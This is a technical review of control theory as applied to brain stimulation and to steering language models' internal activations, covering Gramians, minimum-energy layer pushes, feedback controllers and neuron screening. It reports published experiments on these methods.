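Most applications of the theory to the brain involve no stimulation. Manjunatha, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes*, explain that researchers have mainly used controllability scores to summarise features of brain scans linked to cognitive function. For example, Pasqualetti and colleagues cite a study of 882 people by Tang and colleagues, in which the scores differed with age and cognitive ability. They also cite their own finding that the scores differ after mild traumatic brain injury.

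Such results may be useful for diagnosis, but they don't test whether a signal at a high-scoring region changes brain activity as predicted. Connections change with age and injury, so scores calculated from them can change too. Suweis and colleagues recommend checking whether controllability still predicts the outcome after accounting for simpler measures, such as the number of connections. The scores follow the number of connections so closely that they may add little to the prediction.

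### Stimulating patients and volunteers

Khambhati and colleagues tested the theory in 94 epilepsy patients at eight hospitals, who already had electrodes in their brains so that surgeons could locate the source of their seizures. They stimulated an average of three sites per patient, with about 1,650 bursts at each site. Every burst had a randomly chosen frequency, strength and duration. They compared electrical activity in the half-second before each burst with two half-second windows after it, and used recordings without stimulation to estimate how much activity drifts on its own.

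One hypothesis was that stimulating regions with high modal controllability would cause a larger shift in a pattern of activity linked to forming memories. This prediction came from the earlier theory, independently of these recordings. The study found that stimulating weakly connected regions pushed the brain towards states that are harder to reach and changed how strongly downstream regions interacted with the rest of the brain.

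This is better evidence than a correlation with age, because the researchers intervened. They also randomised the bursts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of stimulation strength from other influences. But they chose sites from the places where patients already had electrodes, giving priority to areas thought to be involved in memory, rather than choosing at random or by controllability. Modal controllability is also so closely tied to weak connections that this comparison can hardly separate their effects. Choosing a poorly connected region might work as well. The outcome was also a marker of memory formation rather than memory itself, because the patients weren't performing a task.

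Magnetic stimulation through the skull doesn't require surgery. Medaglia and colleagues reported in 2018 that controllability in part of the frontal lobe was related to how much this stimulation affected language performance. Suweis and colleagues doubted that a theory of control from one region could explain the effect of an ordinary magnetic pulse, because such control requires impossible amounts of energy. This objection applies to full control but not to a small push in an easy direction, which may require little energy from one region. Their concern that a region's controllability score closely tracks its number of connections is harder to answer.

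Reviewers also disagree about how well the theory predicts responses to stimulation. Karrer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that data from implanted electrodes demonstrate its usefulness for such predictions, but in 2024 Manjunatha and colleagues described its predictive success as limited.

### Measuring the Gramian directly

White-matter scans leave out the direction and sign of each connection, but measuring how the brain responds to a pulse can avoid the need for a wiring diagram. Shikauchi, Takemi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying State-Dependent Control Properties of Brain Dynamics from Perturbation Responses*, used the fact that a single pulse of size 1, sent into a linear system at rest, produces the states B, AB, A²B and so on. These are the columns of Kalman's matrix. Placing the recorded states side by side in a table X therefore gives

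W = XXᵀ

without anyone knowing A or B. In the earlier two-node example, a pulse at node 1 produces the readings (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0.1). Multiplying this table by its transpose gives the same Gramian as before, with rows (1.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.01).

The method assumes that A stays the same at every step, so a pulse's effect after three steps equals the final effect of a pulse sent three steps before the end. Each layer of a language model has its own A, so an experimenter would have to push at each layer in turn and record the resulting change in the final vector.

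Shikauchi and colleagues applied the method to 17 healthy volunteers, using recordings from 2016 and 2017. Each volunteer received 100 magnetic pulses to the hand area of the left motor cortex in each of six conditions, including rest, moving a finger and imagining the movement. The researchers used the first 60 milliseconds of the response at 63 electrodes. In every participant and condition, three of the Gramian's 63 directions accounted for 90% of the total response. A pulse at this site therefore moves the recorded activity mainly in a few directions, which is consistent with the theory for a single input.

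The directions distinguished rest from movement better than the size of the response did, but neither could distinguish real from imagined movement. The way the sessions were arranged may partly explain this. Shikauchi and colleagues mixed the right-hand conditions, which the method couldn't separate, at random within the same sessions. They recorded the other conditions in separate sessions, usually only one for each resting condition, so differences between sessions could look like differences between brain states. They checked for this and judged their results robust.

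Two other features of the method may distort the Gramian. It treats all activity after the pulse as a response to the pulse, including activity that would have occurred anyway. The pulse also disrupts the electrodes, so the researchers filled in the first 20 of the 60 milliseconds with a straight line.

The study compares brain states but doesn't predict the result of a new stimulation. A direct test would be to estimate the Gramian from some pulses, calculate a sequence of pulses that should produce a chosen pattern, and then deliver it.

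### Controlling less of the brain

Manjunatha and colleagues also calculated where to stimulate, but with a different model and goal. They fitted a linear model of 74 brain regions to resting scans from 76 adults. The model's connections have a direction, and about 40% are negative. Correlations between regions in the model resembled those in the scans, with an average agreement of 0.78.

Controlling all 74 regions was still unrealistic. When fewer than about 15% of the regions received a signal, the worst-case energy exceeded 10¹², which implies signals roughly 100,000 times larger than the activity they are meant to produce. For a fixed set of drivers, the energy grew exponentially with the number of randomly chosen targets, and somewhat more slowly when the targets belonged to the same brain system.

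Controlling one region from another is much easier. The energy needed is 1 divided by the total squared response of the target to a pulse at the driver, so a strong negative connection helps as much as a strong positive one. Indirect routes also affect the energy. The strength of the direct connection correlated with the energy at only about −0.4 for positive connections, but the combined effect of direct and indirect routes, measured 14 seconds after a pulse, correlated with it at about −0.7. The ordinary correlation between two regions' activity is easier to measure but predicted the energy poorly, with a correlation of −0.16.

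Regions with strong outgoing connections made the best drivers, and the strength of incoming connections made no difference. Gu and colleagues used symmetric scans, which can't distinguish outgoing connections from incoming ones.

The best drivers varied greatly between people. Across the 76 adults, a region's rank as a driver had a standard deviation of about 20 places, close to the 21 or so expected if the 74 regions were ranked at random. An average ranking is therefore almost useless for choosing a driver in a particular person. Some of this variation may be error in the fitted models, because each one estimates thousands of possible connections from a scan of about 15 minutes. Ranks as targets were more consistent, with a standard deviation below 10 for many regions.

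Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks*, reduced the goal in another way, by controlling a few broad patterns of activity instead of individual regions. They took the patterns from the wiring, using the eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian, which run from coarse patterns to fine ones. For three regions in a row, they are:

- (1, 1, 1), the same activity everywhere
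- (1, 0, −1), a difference between the two ends
- (1, −2, 1), a difference between the middle and the ends

Controlling a few of these patterns is output control, with one row of C for each pattern. In brain networks with 214 regions, based on scans of 6,134 people, the smallest eigenvalue was positive and numerically reliable for control from any single region once the goal contained five patterns or fewer.

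The gain comes from leaving the rest of the brain's state free. In simulations, Ben Messaoud and colleagues found that controlling fewer patterns made it easier to reach the chosen values, but left the full state less like the intended one. They found the same when they used a stroke patient's recordings to calculate how to move the brain from rest to imagining a hand movement. With one driver, the model could reach a few broad patterns accurately, but activity across all 200 regions bore little resemblance to the target. This mismatch matters if the few patterns leave out what the patient needs.

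Reducing the number of patterns doesn't guarantee success either. In the row of three, a signal at the middle region reaches both ends equally, so it cannot produce the second pattern.

Karrer and colleagues describe a different fix for the numerical problem, which is to allow large inputs at the chosen regions and small random inputs everywhere else. This makes the calculation more stable, but the result no longer shows what the chosen regions could do alone.

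### Choosing regions by what they reach

*Persistent Homology Broadens the Controllable Subspace in Human Structural Connectomes* (Sale, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing up to five driver regions in brain networks from 70 people. One picks the regions with the greatest total connection strength. The other picks regions in the most prominent loops, which are closed paths through several regions.

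The average energy differed by only about 0.2%. In the most detailed networks, which had 219 regions, the energy hardly depended on the choice. The energies of half the candidate sets fell within a range of about 0.6%.

Part of this flat result may come from the calculation. Sale and colleagues adjusted the Gramian to keep it from being nearly singular, which normally means adding a small number to every eigenvalue. With so few drivers, most of the original eigenvalues are probably much smaller than the number added. The directions that are hard to control would then each contribute the same amount to the average energy, whichever regions receive the signal. They found the same result with other sizes of adjustment, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

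The driver sets differed more in the directions they could reach. Sets chosen by loops spread their influence over nearly one more direction on average, and the ratio between their easiest and hardest directions was three to four times smaller. This advantage remained after Sale and colleagues removed the best-connected regions from the network.

The better method depends on the target. In networks of 68 regions, drivers chosen using loops needed 10% less energy to activate the visual areas at the back of the brain, but about 9% more to activate association areas, which combine information from several senses. In networks of 219 regions, these differences shrank to 1% and 1.5%. Each method did best on targets near the regions it tends to select.

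These comparisons come from the same kind of symmetric white-matter model that Gu and colleagues used, and nobody stimulated the 70 people's brains. To test the two methods, researchers could choose one site by each method in the same person, match the sites for number of connections, and record in advance which target each site should move more. Stimulating both sites would then show whether the calculation adds anything to counting connections.

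## Calculating low-energy interventions in language models

Unlike a brain researcher, anyone with a language model's weights can calculate the effect of a small intervention, then check the calculation by running the model with that intervention.

### From a prompt to a set of pushes

For one prompt and one behaviour, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the last token's vector at every layer.
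2. Linearise each layer around its recorded vector, which gives the matrices A(1) to A(L).
3. Choose a steering direction v(ℓ) of length 1 for each layer, usually from the average vectors on prompts with and without the behaviour.
4. Calculate each layer's gain h(ℓ) on the final score.
5. Find the pushes that reach the target score with the least energy.

Each matrix in Llama 3.1 8B would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, but a single score can be analyzed without writing them out. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, gives the score's sensitivity to every number in the stream at every layer in one backward pass. Multiplying a layer's sensitivities by the matching entries of v(ℓ) and adding up the results gives h(ℓ). For the preference for "Le" over "The", one forward and one backward pass therefore give all 32 gains.

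For step 5, write the pushes as a list u and the gains as a list h. The linear model predicts a change in score of h·u, the sum of each push times its gain, and this has to equal the target Δy. As in the earlier Gramian calculation, the cheapest list has no part that costs energy without changing the score, so u must be a multiple of h. Putting u = ah into h·u = Δy gives a = Δy/‖h‖², so

u = Δy·h / ‖h‖²

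where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared gains. Each layer gets a push in proportion to its gain, and the total energy is Δy²/‖h‖², which is the earlier energy formula for the case of one score.

Suppose that a model has four layers with gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and that the target is 1. Then ‖h‖² is 0.85, and the options compare as follows:

| Where to push | Pushes at layers 1 to 4 | Energy |
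| --- | --- | --- |
| All layers, in proportion to gain | 0.12, 0.24, 0.94, 0.47 | 1.18 |
| The two best layers | 0, 0, 1, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| The best layer | 0, 0, 1.25, 0 | 1.56 |
| All layers equally | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.78 |
| The last layer | 0, 0, 0, 2.5 | 6.25 |

Leaving out the two weakest layers raises the energy by only 6%. Pushing all layers equally takes 51% more energy than the optimum. In general, equal pushes take 1 + (s/m)² times the optimal energy, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the gains, so they are nearly optimal when the gains are similar.

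The ranking depends on how effort is measured. Skifstad and colleagues note that the typical length of the activation vector varies between layers, so a push of 1 may disturb one layer much more than another. Suppose the typical length is 20 at layer 3 and 60 at layer 4, and the gains per unit are 0.8 and 0.4. A push of 1% of the typical length then changes the score by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at layer 3 and by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at layer 4. By this measure, layer 4 is the better control point, although its gain per unit is half as large.

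### A small model of GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested whether a much smaller linear model could predict the gains. They compressed the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2-large's residual stream to 32 at each layer. The first measures the position along the steering direction. The other 31 measure it along directions that pushes at earlier layers spread into, much like the columns AB, A²B and so on in Kalman's condition. Replacing those 31 directions with random ones made the predictions worse.

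They used ten text classification tasks, including toxicity, irony and film reviews. For each task, they used separate sets of prompts to find the steering directions, linearise the layers and measure the true gains. To measure a gain, they added and subtracted a push of 0.1 before a layer and compared the final scores. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gains. A rank correlation of 1 means the small model ranks the layers in the same order as the measured gains.

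| Model | Layers | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The best layer depended on the task. For some tasks the gain rose almost all the way to the last layer, while for others it was high across a wide band of middle and late layers. A fixed rule such as "always push at the last layer" would therefore often lead to a poor choice of layer.

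Next, they used the predicted gains to divide a push among the layers of GPT-2-large. They scaled all the pushes together until the full model reached the target, so the small model determined only the proportions. Equal pushes at every layer often took two to five times as much energy, and pushing only at the last layer frequently took about ten times as much. By the formula above, a ratio of two to five means that the standard deviation of the gains is one to two times their mean. Gains this uneven are encouraging for anyone who wants to use only a few layers. However, they did not test pushing only at the layer with the highest gain, which is the most relevant alternative. In the four-layer example, pushing only at that layer comes much closer to the optimum than pushing only at the last layer.

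Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger models are easier to describe with a small linear model. Their evidence comes from three models in one family, released in 2019, and most of the improvement is between the second and the third. The number of dimensions may not explain this improvement. With one steering direction per layer, pushes in the 12-layer GPT-2 can reach at most 12 dimensions on any one prompt, so 32 numbers should be more than enough to describe them. A likelier explanation for GPT-2's lower correlation is that its layers respond less consistently to different prompts. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on larger or newer models.

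The score in these experiments is the final vector's position along the steering direction, and the target shifts ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. Nettasinghe and Joseph did not test whether such shifts change the text the model generates. They describe the method as local and say its results need checking in the full model.

Larger pushes make the linear prediction less reliable. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability that a concept appears in the output follows an S-shaped curve as the push grows. Suppose the probability starts at 1.8%, at the flat bottom of a standard S-curve (the logistic function), and a push moves it 4 units along the curve. The gain at the starting point predicts a probability of 8.9%, but the true value is 50%. It is therefore better to calculate with the model's raw scores, as in the French example, than with probabilities. *Leverage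 Is Not Reach* (2026) found that too large a push on a single neuron makes the output collapse into repetition or scrambled text, so useful pushes also have an upper limit.

### A regulator that measures as it steers

The pushes calculated so far are fixed in advance, so they can't correct an error that appears while the model runs. Skifstad and colleagues adapted a standard method from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator, which measures the state at each step and adjusts the next push. It chooses pushes that minimise the sum of two penalties, one on squared errors and one on squared pushes.

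With one layer, a gain of g and a gap of e between the current score and the target, the cost of a push u is

q(e − gu)² + ru²

where q and r set the weight of each penalty. The cheapest push is u = qge/(qg² + r). If q, g and e are all 1, then r = 1 gives a push of 0.5, which closes half the gap, and r = 0.1 gives a push of 0.91. The regulator therefore doesn't insist on reaching the target, unlike the minimum-energy formula, and stops short when the remaining improvement isn't worth the effort.

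With many layers, the calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the push at each layer takes account of what later layers will do to it. The result is

u(ℓ) = (β*(ℓ) − β(ℓ)) K(ℓ)v(ℓ)

Here β(ℓ) is the current strength of the feature, measured along the direction v(ℓ), β*(ℓ) is its target, and K(ℓ) is a matrix computed in advance. If the target is 5, a prompt with a strength of 4 gets a fifth of the push that a prompt with a strength of 0 gets. This helps when prompts need pushes of different sizes, although the regulator measures a feature inside the model and not the text itself.

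Recalculating K(ℓ) for every token would be too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculated it once, around the average activations for prompts with the desired behaviour. This is reasonable only if a layer's matrix A(ℓ) is similar from prompt to prompt. They checked this on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by comparing 50 matrices at each layer. They scored how closely the strongest directions of two matrices matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Even for prompts about the same concept, the score was only about 0.5 in the middle layers.

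The stored matrices are therefore only a rough guide in the middle of the model, which may be an important place to steer. *Steering by Influence* (2026) scored examples by their relevance to a concept and found the scores concentrated in the middle layers. It suggests that steering these layers more strongly would disrupt the model less, but did not test this. The similarity measure also covers only the strongest directions, which may not include a given steering direction.

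*FishBack* (2026) provides some evidence that reusing a matrix can work well. It moves a model's internal vector in 30 small steps. Recalculating the matrix at every step took about 30 times as much computation as keeping the first one, and was also less accurate because each new estimate added its own error. But those steps all start from the same prompt, whereas the regulator uses the same matrices for different prompts.

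### What the regulator achieved and what it cost

Skifstad and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and used a classifier to count toxic continuations, repeating the test five times. They also measured perplexity, which is how surprising another language model finds the output (lower usually means more fluent), and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell shows the result without and then with the regulator:

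| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16%, 0.18% | 8.95, 12.26 | 54.5%, 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14%, 0.12% | 6.74, 8.35 | 66.0%, 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26%, 0.12% | 8.30, 9.01 | 79.4%, 78.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72%, 0.22% | 8.61, 8.83 | 82.5%, 82.8% |

Toxic output fell by a factor of 17 to 43 in these models, somewhat less than the 30 to 50 stated in the paper's text. General knowledge hardly changed. Perplexity rose by 37% in the smallest model and by 3% in the largest, so this steering may degrade larger models less. Skifstad and colleagues selected the settings that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity acceptable, so results with settings chosen in advance might be worse.

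The second test used questions that invite common misconceptions. Its main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

| Model | Truthful and informative | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6%, 67.8% | 51.9%, 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2%, 63.6% | 64.7%, 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2%, 76.3% | 78.8%, 71.7% |
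| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3%, 84.7% | 82.8%, 75.4% |

Here the side effects were larger. Both Qwen models lost more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a decline that the truthfulness score doesn't show. If the limit on lost accuracy were 2 points, only the Llama result would pass.

To test how much the backwards calculation adds, Skifstad and colleagues built a simpler controller that aims for the same feature strengths but doesn't predict what later layers will do. In the three smaller models, it left four to six times as many toxic continuations as the regulator. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the two rates were too close to separate (0.28% and 0.22%). On truthfulness, the regulator scored 76.3% against 61.5% in Qwen-2.5-14B, but it led by less than one point in Llama-3-8B. Prediction helps in some models, but much of the regulator's benefit may come from measuring the feature and adjusting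 the push.

The set of control points is still large, because the regulator acts on the whole residual stream at every layer. Since K(ℓ)v(ℓ) is a fixed vector, the controller for one feature adjusts only one number per layer as it runs, but in Llama-3-8B it can change about 131,000 values for every new token. Its cost function penalises large changes but does not reward leaving a layer or coordinate unchanged.

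Memory is another limit because calculating the layer matrices takes a lot of it. Skifstad and colleagues ran only limited tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters because of the computation required.

### Correcting an error that persists

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, the PID controller found in many industrial machines. The paper shows that several common steering methods are a form of proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error, here the difference between the average activations with and without the desired behaviour.

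Proportional control can leave an error that never disappears. Suppose that each layer passes the error on unchanged and adds 1 to it, and that the push removes half of whatever error it finds. The error then settles at 2, where the push removes exactly what the next layer adds. PID control uses two more terms:

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the error at layer k and the three K's are constants. The second term adds up past errors, so the push keeps growing until the error is gone. This can overshoot the target, and the third term dampens the overshoot by reacting to how quickly the error is changing.

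Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this on a randomly initialised 150-layer model and a trained Qwen model. In tests on text, they added the two terms to an existing steering method. Toxic output in Gemma-2-2B fell from 4.17% to 0.51% with the terms and to 0.68% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 0.72% with the terms and to 1.21% without them. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 points in Llama.

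When Skifstad and colleagues repeated the test, the result for Llama was almost identical, at 0.70%. But PID steering did not help in Qwen-2.5-14B, where 3.52% of continuations were toxic, compared with 3.26% without steering. A closely related method without the extra terms also failed in that model, so the cause was probably the steering vectors or the tuning, not the PID terms. Skifstad and colleagues also point out that Nguyen and colleagues calculate their pushes in advance from average errors, so the pushes don't depend on the prompt.

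### Gramians of artificial networks

The methods above calculate the effect of pushes along chosen directions. Other researchers used Gramians to rank the parts of a network, but did not test whether pushing a high-ranking part has more effect.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* analyses two tiny networks, with four and six hidden neurons. It uses Gramians to combine the input's influence on each neuron and the neuron's direct influence on the output into a single importance score. For the four-neuron network, the published numbers are enough to work out the gain of each neuron as well:

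| Neuron | Importance score | Gain on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, first | 0.191 | 0.27 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.020 | −0.37 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.002 | −0.44 |

Directly pushing the neuron with the highest importance score has the smallest effect, and pushing the one with the lowest score has the second-largest. This is because, in a network with one input, the score ranks neurons only by how strongly the input moves them. The score may help show where an input's influence travels, but it would be a poor way to choose control points.

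The ranking also depends on the input. In the six-neuron network, switching to an input that nearly shuts off many neurons cut the strength of the main internal pathway from 0.198 to 0.060 and changed which neurons contributed to it most. A small set chosen on one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

Mamba is a type of language model that fits control theory more naturally than a transformer does. Instead of attention, it uses a hidden state that each token updates by a linear rule, whose matrices depend on the token. The order of the tokens serves as time. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, scored each token by adding up its effects on a layer's outputs at that token and all later ones. Across three models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores in late layers were 6 to 11 times those in early layers.

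The score does not show that late layers are better places to steer, because it measures a token's effect on the outputs of the same layer, not on the text. A layer with larger numbers gets a higher score even if later layers scale its output down. The calculation also takes absolute values, so effects that would cancel out are added together. The paper's findings about position are also inconsistent. The abstract reports that recent tokens have more influence, but the results section reports that early ones do.

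*X-VMamba* (2025) applies a Gramian to Mamba models that process images, to find which parts of an image most influence the hidden state. The calculation takes very little compute because each component of the state evolves separately. If a component keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and receives the input with strength b, its Gramian is b²/(1 − a²). With b = 1, the Gramian is 5.3 for a component that keeps 90% and 1.3 for one that keeps 50%. This shortcut doesn't work for a transformer's residual stream, where every layer mixes the coordinates.

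### From low energy to few control points

Minimizing energy favours spreading the pushes out, because a push of 0.1 adds only 0.01 when squared. Minimizing the sum of their absolute sizes instead favours concentrating them. In the four-layer example, the lowest possible sum is 1.25, with the whole push at layer 3, while the lowest-energy schedule has a sum of 1.76. If some combination of pushes can bring several scores to chosen values, at least one combination with the lowest sum uses no more control points than there are scores. This is a standard result in linear programming, and it holds whether the candidates are layers or neurons.

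However, the remaining pushes are larger, so they are more likely to leave the range in which the linear model is accurate. Steering a single layer can also fail outright. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer changed the feature there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers did change the output. The steering directions came from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a feature in the activations. A direction that detects a feature well can still have almost no gain on the output, and calculating the gain first would probably have revealed the problem.

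Regulators that use only a few control points remain mostly untested. *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) derives the least-effort control for an idealised transformer with continuous depth, but leaves approximating it with interventions at a few layers to future work. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) instead limits the share of tokens its controller may steer. Within that limit, the controller steers more tokens when the model has been off target for a while.

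*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to controlling a small set of neurons with feedback. It steers models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task. The new controller compares a quantity such as height with its target at each moment and adjusts each selected neuron separately. It calculates how strongly to drive the neurons, but someone has to select them first.

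## Finding single neurons and attention heads that shift behaviour

Researchers usually find control points such as the robot controller's neurons in three stages. First they decide what kind of unit to look for, such as neurons, attention heads or directions. Then they shortlist candidates by running a screen that takes little compute over all such units. Finally, they intervene on each candidate at several strengths and check the output.

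For the French example, someone could run Llama 3.1 8B on a set of English texts and their French translations, record all 459,000 neurons in each run, and rank them by the difference in average activation between the two languages. Pushing the top 50 at five doses on 20 prompts would take 5,000 runs, compared with about 46 million for every neuron in the model.

### Neurons, features and directions

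For years, researchers doubted that single neurons were useful units, because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is meant to represent one concept.

Several recent studies suggest that neurons are better units of analysis than they had seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which roughly means that describing how a model does a task takes no more neurons than features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations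 separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%, but it used weaker tools and an older model. The 90% estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata accepts that it depends on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines.

For steering, what a neuron adds to the residual stream matters more than what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but activating it promotes "John" in both.

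Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, gives more direct evidence. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without any training, based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods.

This doesn't mean that each behaviour has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model at every step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of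 its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about 20 times as many per token. Larger models may still be easy to steer with a few neurons, because preserving all of a model's predictions is much harder than shifting one behaviour.

### Detecting a concept is not steering it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared features and other directions on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they had the model answer ten ordinary instructions while steering it to mention the concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects the concept in text, on a scale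 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
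| Linear probe (a direction trained to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detects concepts almost as well as any other method but is the worst in the table at steering. Choosing features by detection instead of by label greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. A vector trained only for steering didn't work either, scoring 0.026. The best single direction was trained on both tasks together.

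Features may steer better than these results suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many published labels were poor, so they relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. For each site, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

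Part of this improvement comes from an easier task. AxBench starts with a concept and requires a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Someone who wants to steer toward a specific concept can't choose a different one because it has a better feature. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were simpler. But features nearly closed the gap with prompting on the score for the concept alone, so better labels probably helped.

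Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method.

### Ways to screen

Comparing activations between prompts, as in the French example, takes little compute but has the weakness that AxBench exposed. A neuron that is more active on French text may only detect French, without causing the model to write it.

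Attribution instead scores each neuron by its estimated effect on the output. The simplest estimate is the gradient, which gives every neuron's gain in one backward pass, as it did for layers. This is a more direct way to find neurons that shift behaviour than a contrast, but it only estimates the effect of very small changes to a neuron's activation.

Neurons can also be chosen by matching their output vectors against the model's vocabulary to see which words they promote. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* used this method to look for neurons whose 20 most promoted words were close in meaning to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Neurons with mixed meanings were discarded by hand, which left ten. Holding neurons at strong fixed values cut the robot's success rate from 71.37% to as low as 1.8%, while adjusting the strength by feedback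 kept it near the original level.

For single neurons, one can also skip the screen and test them all. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

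That 3.9% is a useful baseline, because a screen for neurons that change the model's persona should find them at a higher rate. But the library covers only one prompt, and a language model assigned the labels. Strong pushes also make replies unstable. In a repeat test that ran the prompts in different batches, 536 of 580 clear personas appeared again.

Testing every pair of neurons in a large network is still impractical, but a short list of 50 neurons has only 1,225 pairs. Screening neurons one at a time to make that list could discard a neuron that shifts behaviour only in combination with another.

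### The dose as a rotation

The same change in activation can have no effect in one neuron and turn the output to gibberish in another. *Leverage Is Not Reach* explains why. Changing a neuron's activation by t adds t·v to the residual stream r, where v is the neuron's output vector. Later layers normalise the stream before using it, which removes its length and keeps only its direction. The effect therefore depends on how far the change turns the stream towards v.

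The natural unit of dose is

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

which is the dose at which the push is as long as the stream itself. For most neurons, r and v are almost perpendicular before the push, so r and t·v form two sides of a right triangle. The alignment between the pushed stream and v is then

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t/B

An alignment of 0 means the two are perpendicular, and 1 means they point the same way. At a dose of B, the stream has turned by 45 degrees.

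One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add. Given a problem such as 3 + 4 =, the model normally answers 7, but with enough of a push it answers 12. Anyone can score these answers exactly, without a judge. Converting the reported alignments into doses gives:

| Dose (multiples of B) | Rotation | Alignment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | Adds |
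| 0.31 | 17° | 0.30 | Starts to multiply |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | Multiplies |
| 1.13 | 49° | 0.75 | Output starts to break down |
| 1.55 | 57° | 0.84 | Output collapses |

The neuron has a control window because the behaviour flips before the text collapses. If the collapse came first, no dose would work. A neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B also has a window, and pushing it switched the model's output from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts. (Safety behaviour can also depend on a small number of neurons.)

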